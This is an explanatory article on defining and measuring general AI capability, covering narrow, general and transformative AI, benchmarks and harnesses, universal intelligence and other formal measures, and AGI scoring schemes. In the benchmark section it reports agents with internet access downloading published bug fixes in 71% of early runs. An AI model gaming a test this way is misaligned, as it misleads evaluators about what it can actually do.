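# General AI Capability: How It Is Defined and Measured, and When Narrow Systems Can Be Transformative

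## What narrow, general and transformative mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that people do with their minds, such as translating a letter or choosing a chess move. For most of the field's history, each system did one such job. A chatbot like ChatGPT can do many, including translating the letter, commenting on the chess move and writing the code for a website. People who forecast where this leads describe AI systems as narrow, general or transformative. These words refer to different properties, and a system can rank high on one and low on another, but people often use them as if they were steps on a single scale with transformative at the top.

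### Performance, breadth and effect

Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Breadth, or generality, is how many different kinds of task the system can do. Effect is how much the world changes because people use the system.

A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. It multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, but can do almost nothing else. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, Musser contrasts it with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

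A system's performance and breadth do not determine how large its effects are. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, changed chess but had little effect elsewhere. A broad system may also change little if it makes too many mistakes or costs too much to run. The definitions also allow a narrow system to have very large effects, which is the combination that matters most for forecasting. For example, a program that could only design new materials might still remake the energy industry if one of its designs were good enough. Unlike performance and breadth, effect also depends on conditions outside the system, including prices, laws and firms' willingness to change their habits.

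Breadth is hard to judge because someone has to decide what counts as one task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines narrow AI as AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones. Yet it lists AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt such programs to several tasks, including predicting how proteins interact and designing small ring-shaped proteins. A biochemist would agree that these tasks are different, but almost anyone else would see them as very similar and so count AlphaFold 3 as narrow under the report's definition.

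### How a language model comes to have many uses

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The program does this calculation with a neural network, which is a very long series of simple arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers called weights.

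The weights start out useless. During pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network. At each point, the training software compares the network's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the network gives that token.

Predicting how a text continues is formally as narrow a task as chess, with one kind of input, one kind of output and one score, but doing it well takes much broader knowledge. The best prediction after "17 × 6 =" is the product, so arithmetic helps. The next line of a computer program depends on what the program is for, and the next sentence of an angry letter in French depends on French and on why the writer is angry. People have written down a large part of what they know, and a model trained to keep reducing its prediction error over all of that text has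 to learn much of that knowledge. Users draw on it by describing their task in words, so that the likely continuation is the answer. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, bases his argument that language models are general on this point.

There are numbers for how well the models predict. The usual measure is log-perplexity, the average surprise per token:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all tokens before it)

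Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports how the company's models scored on internal code kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of written-out reasoning. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce major new results in mathematics. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is customary, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens to a choice among 2.1. Oddly, this small drop accompanied a large change in what the models can do, and OpenAI concedes that nobody could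 have predicted which ability would appear at which score.

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, roughly accounts for the model's breadth, but a large share of its performance comes later. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a correct solution to a sum. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 predict text about equally well although almost three years separate them. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer.

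### The model and the software around it

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. People use systems, which combine one or more models with other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other functions.

The surrounding software matters most when the system acts as an agent, working through a long task in many steps. This software, called the harness (some researchers say scaffold), decides what text the model receives at each step, runs the tools it calls for, passes back the results and shortens the record when it grows too long. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, stress how much depends on the harness, because the model has no memory from one step to the next except what the harness feeds back in.

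When an agent completes a task, the ability could be credited to the model alone or to the whole system, including its tools. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would test the whole system, because companies often do not disclose the parts and testing a bare model shows little about the product in use. They admit the awkward result that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, much as if a person became cleverer when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web, its score on questions about historical events reflects its searching and not its memory.

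### Benchmarks, held-out tests and human baselines

Most claims about what AI can do rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in published software. The AI system tries to fix each one, and automated tests check whether the fix works.

When a test's tasks are public, the answers may be public too. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) let agents use the internet during SWE-bench Verified. In 71% of the early runs with the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, the agent downloaded the published repair, and Liu and Han discarded those results. Training on the answers, which researchers call contamination, gives a model the same advantage and is harder to detect. A held-out test guards against contamination by keeping its items private, so that developers can't train on them, on purpose or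 by accident.

A score of 70% also means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group can change the result, since a system may beat the average adult at contract law and still be worse than every contract lawyer. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. That baseline is sensible for measuring breadth, but it is a low standard for professional work.

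Researchers disagree about how much the harness distorts comparisons. Zhang and colleagues cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a commercial one. That 9.5-point gain was about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models in the standard harness. They conclude that the harness often matters more than the model when models of similar strength are compared on long tasks.

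Liu and Han object that nearly all such comparisons rest on a single run, even though agents' results vary between runs. They tested seven models in three harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. Some pairings of model and harness did show a real effect, but its direction varied. The OpenCode harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led another harness by 14 with a different one. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, shows the same inconsistency for four models tested in two harnesses. Liu and Han's reruns make the stronger claim about harnesses look exaggerated, but it is still unsafe to leave the harness out of a reported score, because nobody can tell in advance which pairings will be exceptions.

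### Where "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on arms races, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud feared that factories and armies able to run without people would tempt rival states into sudden rearmament. He used the phrase for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. His definition includes both high performance and breadth, and he cared about these systems because of the effects of replacing people.

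His paper went largely unnoticed among AI researchers, and the phrase was later coined again independently. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel dropped that title as too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. When he asked friends for ideas, Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, say 2001. The editors had also considered "strong AI", but that would have implied that existing programs were "weak", which seemed rude to their builders. The philosopher John Searle had also already used the term for a thesis about whether machines can have minds.

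The book's definition of AGI requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied settings, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. Unlike Gubrud's definition, it sets no human standard. A slow but adaptable machine could meet it and be of no use in Gubrud's factory, while a system that replaced every factory manager without learning anything new would meet only Gubrud's. Goertzel finds the word "general" problematic because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. He treats generality as a matter of degree, separate from how intelligent a system is.

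### Why "transformative AI" was added

Holden Karnofsky's organisation, the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much AI could matter, and whether machines resembled human minds was irrelevant to that question. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) therefore defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The essay also gives a more detailed definition. This is a very high bar, and Open Philanthropy has warned readers not to confuse it with the looser use of "transformative technologies" in business.

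Karnofsky wanted a term that included systems lacking many human abilities. For example, an AI might speed up one important branch of science but be poor at everything else. Such a system would not be AGI, and its risks and benefits could differ from those of AGI. It might also come sooner, since there are more ways to build something transformative than to copy the whole range of human thought. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, makes the same distinction, defining AGI by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effects on the world.

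Researchers cannot test in advance whether a system meets a definition based on its effects. They can test its abilities before anyone uses it, but they can only predict an industrial revolution or recognise one afterwards.

### Why a date needs a definition

A forecast of "AGI by 2030" can't be checked unless the forecaster says what AGI means. METR's *AGI*, an overview from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Another definition sets a threshold of $100 billion in profits, which a company could in principle reach with one lucrative narrow product. A third requires economic growth of 10% a year, which might not follow until years after a machine was as able as any human if firms were slow to adopt it. METR uses AGI to mean AI that automates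 the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that take months. These thresholds could be reached decades apart, and some might be reached without the others. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close, whether people agreed depended largely on which definition they used.

Fixing the definitions also shows what one forecast can tell about another. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Part of his evidence was a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked researchers about something else: machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The researchers' median date for a 10% chance of that was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky argued that a machine of this kind would very probably be transformative as well. If it certainly would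 be, then for any date t

P(transformative AI by t) ≥ P(machines able to do most professions by t)

and the survey gives a minimum for his own estimate. (He distrusted it anyway, since he thought most of the answers were off the cuff.) The inequality does not run the other way. A forecaster who expects transformative AI by some date, because a narrow system might transform one science, has given no reason to expect machines that can do most jobs by then.

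## Formal definitions of generality

Whether AlphaFold 3 is narrow or general depends on how one counts its tasks, and researchers have tried to replace that judgement with a formula. One definition adds up a system's success over every environment that a computer could simulate. Another measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, and a third separates how much a system can do from how evenly it performs. Each definition still requires someone to choose which tasks to include and how to weight them, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two systems.

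### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed psychologists' definitions into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". (Shane Legg also suggested the name AGI.) They then defined each part of that statement mathematically.

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent changes its guess after some rounds. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test fits this form.

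An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each additional bit of complexity. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and that satisfy the cap.

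There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

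Deep Blue does very badly on this measure. The rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so chess has little weight, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of how much reward each action has earned after each observation and usually repeats the best one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives each the weight above, updates on what it has seen, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

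Suppose the sum covers only three environments, with programs 1, 2 and 3 bits long and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that collects the full reward in the first and nothing in the others scores 0.5. A generalist that collects half the reward in all three scores 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.4375. The specialist scores higher because the formula has no term for how evenly a system performs, so a system can make up for failing in many environments by excelling in a few heavily weighted ones.

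### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments. Legg and Hutter therefore measure length on a fixed reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If a different reference machine reversed the lengths in the toy case, the weights would become 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The specialist's score would fall to 0.125 and the generalist's would stay at 0.4375, putting the generalist far ahead even though neither agent had changed.

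The choice of reference machine has little effect on measured complexity but can greatly change the weights. A translator program lets one machine run the other's programs, so the two measures of complexity differ by at most the translator's length. Each weight depends exponentially on complexity, however, so a difference of 10 bits changes it by a factor of about 1,000. Legg and Hutter conceded that agents' rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the machines were simple.

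*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how heavily the score can depend on the choice of universal machine. It puts nearly all the weight on one environment, where the first action AIXI would choose leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. AIXI then scores close to zero, even though every computable environment still has some weight. The paper also proves that any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment where rewards stop as soon as the agent departs from that behaviour.

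These machines are contrived, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural, so we can't simply allow only natural ones. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to derive the weights from how easily machines simulate one another, which failed because the calculation never settles on a stable answer. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard machine must still be chosen. They conclude that the score is entirely subjective. That seems right for the definition as it stands, although it doesn't show that sensible choices of machine would lead to very different assessments of real systems.

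### Defining something that nobody can compute

K is also impossible to compute in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may keep running with no sign of whether they will ever stop.

Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined it as a sequence that passes some list of checks, anyone could construct a patterned sequence that passes. A practical test of intelligence could likewise estimate the full sum by sampling environments. It could also replace K with a computable measure that counts running time as well as length. José Hernández-Orallo had already built a test of this kind for letter series, with items such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m. Legg and Veness later worked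 on approximating the full measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and granted that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

The reply is a good answer to the problem of computation, but it doesn't help with the choice of reference machine, because anyone who samples programs has to write them in some language.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

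Legg and Hutter judge intelligence only by results. They accept that a gigantic look-up table with a good answer for every situation would count as highly intelligent. Chollet takes the opposite view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that a developer can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. Given unlimited practice data, a program that copies the stored response to the most similar past situation could master any video game, yet it would still be unable to handle anything outside the situations it had stored.

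Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- ω is the value that the evaluator places on the task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- C is a curriculum, the course of training that the system goes through, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches θ, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time loses points.
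- P stands for priors: the share of the shortest solution that is already present in the system before training.
- E stands for experience: the relevant new information that the system receives during training, relative to the length of the same solution.
- GD is generalization difficulty: the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. (Chollet's prose describes it as the share that these explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, which is what the argument needs.)

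Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails if −0.1 is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and gives any new point the label of the nearer one classifies −0.1 correctly. Because the shortest program that fits past data may leave out information needed for new cases, Chollet trusts Occam's razor much less than Legg and Hutter do.

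Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same level, with generalisation difficulty (GD) at 0.4 and priors at 0.1 for both. If one needs experience of 0.1, its ratio is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 2. If the other needs 0.7, its ratio is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5, a quarter as much, although both would score the same on a test of skill. A hand-coded chess program scores about zero however well it plays, because its developers have already put the solution in and nothing is left to generalise. Whatever a language model has learned about a task in pre-training counts as priors, so breadth from pre-training earns less credit here than under Legg and Hutter's measure.

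The lengths in Chollet's formula are as uncomputable as K. He offers the formula as a guide for building tests, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, and doesn't claim that it is the one true definition. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, agrees that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that our broad idea of intelligence reduces to it. Which definition is more useful depends on the purpose. The amount of data used to train a system matters to someone who wants to know how it will handle a job that nobody has trained it for, but not to an employer who just wants a bug fixed.

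### Capability and evenness

Neither formula distinguishes a broad but weak system from a strong but patchy one. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) measures breadth and strength separately. Under its definition, a system is fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

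Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves. Then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

generality Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. M grows when the successes lie at higher difficulties, and the spread is zero only if the curve stays at 100% up to some point and then drops straight to zero. Take three systems and tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

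| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves only the tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The middle row could represent a translator who handles French of any difficulty but knows no German. All three rows would have the same average score.

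Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, animals and machines, often using a version rescaled to run from −1 to +1, where 0 means that a system's success does not depend on difficulty. In a maze test, 496 people averaged 0.31, and about 13% scored below zero, meaning they tended to fail on easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). On letter series, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved some difficult items but missed simple ones with other patterns, so they were capable but less general than most of the people tested. In a different test, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

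A system's generality score depends on how difficulty is defined. When the team compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, a type of decision tree was the most general under one measure of difficulty, and a different kind of program was the most general under another. The metric also measures only how evenly a system performs within a chosen range of tasks, not how wide that range is. A pocket calculator that multiplies any numbers that fit its display, but no longer ones, could therefore have infinite generality on multiplication.

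Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to evaluate language models this way instead of asking how intelligent they are. They point out that one model can fail on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest, even if both have the same average. But their own formula for spread measures distance from the average difficulty of the solved tasks, so it gives the same result for the first and third systems in the table, which the 2021 formula separates most sharply.

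### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, from the 1990s, seems to rule out general ability. It shows that no learning or search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose a program has to predict the next bit of a sequence. For every sequence that continues with a 1, another is identical up to that point but continues with a 0. Averaged over all sequences equally, every method is right half the time, including flipping a coin.

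Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their measure does not use. Chollet adds that the problems we meet are nothing like a uniform sample of all conceivable ones. Both replies succeed, but under either one, a learner can be better than others only relative to some assumption about which problems are likely.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that Legg and Hutter's definition is infeasible because a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each. This objection fails against the formula itself, because the weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of environments accounts for nearly all of the score. Leike and Hutter prove that a finite table of AIXI's early moves can come arbitrarily close to the top score, though the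 table would be impossibly large. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues are still right in practice that any system someone can actually build has to be better at some things than at others.

### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general either. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, loses to programs that aren't particularly hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Chollet points out that people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a plane, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point.

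Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Their argument is stronger, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, so that standard would not distinguish a person from a laptop.

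Their further claim that the word is useless doesn't follow. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for the savanna and are unfit for nearly all of the universe, but they can still climb Everest and play basketball. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree within some range of tasks, and people have a great deal of it.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

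In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Majumdar defines AGI relative to four things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution that determines how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. He argues that "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false unless all four are specified.

The proof uses a system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system meets the definition if the distribution consists entirely of the first task, but not if it consists entirely of the second. Majumdar also argues that small changes to the distribution are enough to alter the result. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, and a system never fails on the current distribution but would fail on some rarer task. If that task replaces 6% of the distribution, the system no longer qualifies. Majumdar describes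 such changes as "arbitrarily small", which overstates his theorem. The change in this example has to exceed the 5% tolerance, and a tiny change would be enough only for a system already close to failing the definition.

Some systems can be compared without choosing a distribution over tasks. If one system does at least as well as another on every task, its average is at least as high under any weights. In the earlier toy case, a system that scored 1, 0.5 and 0.5 would match or beat both the specialist and the generalist on any reference machine. The choice of weights matters when each system is better at something, as is usually the case when people argue about whether a machine is as general as a human.

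Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly certify, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI, and that an agent can't reliably certify itself. The argument rests on a classic result in computer science that no program can decide every question about how other programs will behave. People can still estimate a particular system's success rate from a sample of tasks, as benchmarks do.

A formal definition of generality also needs a set of tasks to sample from. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reference machine determines this. In the 2021 metric, whoever lists the tasks and grades their difficulty chooses. Chollet leaves the choice to the evaluator but recommends tasks that matter to people, arguing that researchers can't yet meaningfully assess any other range. Many definitions of AGI also use humans as the standard of comparison.

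## Scoring AI against the range of human mental abilities

Researchers most often measure generality against the range of mental tasks that people can do. Since 2023 they have published three detailed schemes for scoring AI systems this way. The schemes compare AI systems with different groups of people and apply different rules to the results. Depending on the rule, the same system can rate as an expert generalist or score zero.

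### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system's performance and its breadth separately. The group, from Google DeepMind, wanted a definition based on what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. They left out physical tasks but included learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system also qualifies if it could do the work, even if laws or customs keep anyone from using it. Performance has five levels:

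| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person |

Skilled adults are those who have the skill being tested, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate speakers. Each level has a narrow and a general form. Grammarly, which corrects spelling and grammar, is Expert Narrow AI, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is Virtuoso Narrow AI. A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most mental tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting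 facts right. They therefore rated these models Emerging AGI.

The levels can settle arguments that are only about what "AGI" means. When Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI, their standard matched the Emerging level. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Virtuoso. Many other definitions, including Legg's, best fit Competent AGI.

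Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate because a firm rating would need a standard set of tasks, which they did not supply. Because the scheme requires a given level of performance only on "most" tasks, a system at the 50th percentile on 60% of tasks and unable to do the other 40% would qualify as Competent AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, rates the scheme highly for making generality explicit. It also points out that nobody has fixed a procedure for revising the levels, and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to DeepMind, which builds some of the systems being rated.

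Having only two grades of breadth, narrow and general, is also crude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five:

1. One task, such as a single game.
2. A family of closely related tasks, such as board games.
3. Several domains that need different mental abilities.
4. Most domains of human thought.
5. All of them.

On their scale of breadth, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at the first degree and Waymo's driverless cars at the second, where AlphaFold 3 would probably also belong. They place both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that could operate a computer, at the third. They record the differences between those two models under other headings, such as how long a system can act without supervision and how complex its goals can be. Much of the progress in language models therefore doesn't show up on the breadth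 scale.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the literature on human intelligence tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which most modern IQ tests rely.

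Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of giving people many mental tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. Someone who is good at memorising one kind of list is usually good at memorising another, so they group those tests under one ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

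Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten broad abilities 10% of the total and divide that among narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for finding the rule behind a pattern, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to an unstated rule. A question about beliefs describes a shopper carrying a can of mouldy crisps to the till, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. These are the published scores, out of 10 for each ability:

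| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, two of them because it could not process images or sound. GPT-5 scored zero on only one, storing new long-term memories, such as the ending of a draft novel that the user showed it the day before. It also scored zero on parts of other abilities, namely visual reasoning (such as recognising a shape after it has turned), adapting to an unstated rule, and avoiding invented facts. A model that avoids inventing facts would, for example, respond to a question about Napoleon's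 South African campaign by saying that there wasn't one.

A score of 100% is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it means mastering everything tested rather than having a degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short. The scheme describes tasks instead of setting fixed questions, and anyone can grade a system on those tasks with the best tests available at the time. A company therefore can't reach 100% by training on one dataset, but two careful graders may arrive at different totals.

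In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models are well ahead of GPT-5, so its 57% score doesn't show how far current AI is from AGI.

### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

The total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, in which a high score on one ability makes up for a low score on another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. The harmonic mean is stricter again, and the strictest rule simply takes the lowest score. Here is what each rule gives for three imaginary systems:

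| Rule | Nine abilities at 90%, one at 0% | Nine at 90%, one at 10% | All ten at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 81% | 82% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 10% | 50% |

The first system scores much higher than the third under the arithmetic mean but lower under every other rule. If these figures were percentiles among skilled adults, Morris and colleagues would have to call the first system an Expert AGI, since it reaches the 90th percentile on most abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would be like a person with amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

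Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a number that takes several rules into account. All four rules in the table belong to one family:

Mₚ = ( (1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score on ability i, n is the number of abilities, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls toward −∞. Fourati calculates the result for every p from −1 to 1 and averages them. He argues that this is closer to how minds work, because abilities depend on one another. In people, a poor working memory holds back reasoning.

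| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over all p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati used an earlier total for GPT-5, one point higher than the published 57%.)

GPT-5 has a zero among its scores, so their true geometric mean is zero. The middle of its row shows 16% instead because Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks to keep the calculation from breaking down. Replacing zeros with 1% would raise that figure to about 39%, and replacing them with one billionth would lower it to about 8%. The overall 24% also depends partly on this arbitrary choice.

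Under strict rules, small changes in scores near zero also cause large changes in the overall score. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%. The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the narrower abilities inside each broad one, GPT-5's auditory processing score drops from 60% to almost zero, because it scored zero on rhythm, on musical judgement and on telling speech sounds apart. If abilities are divided finely enough, most people will score zero on something, as will machines.

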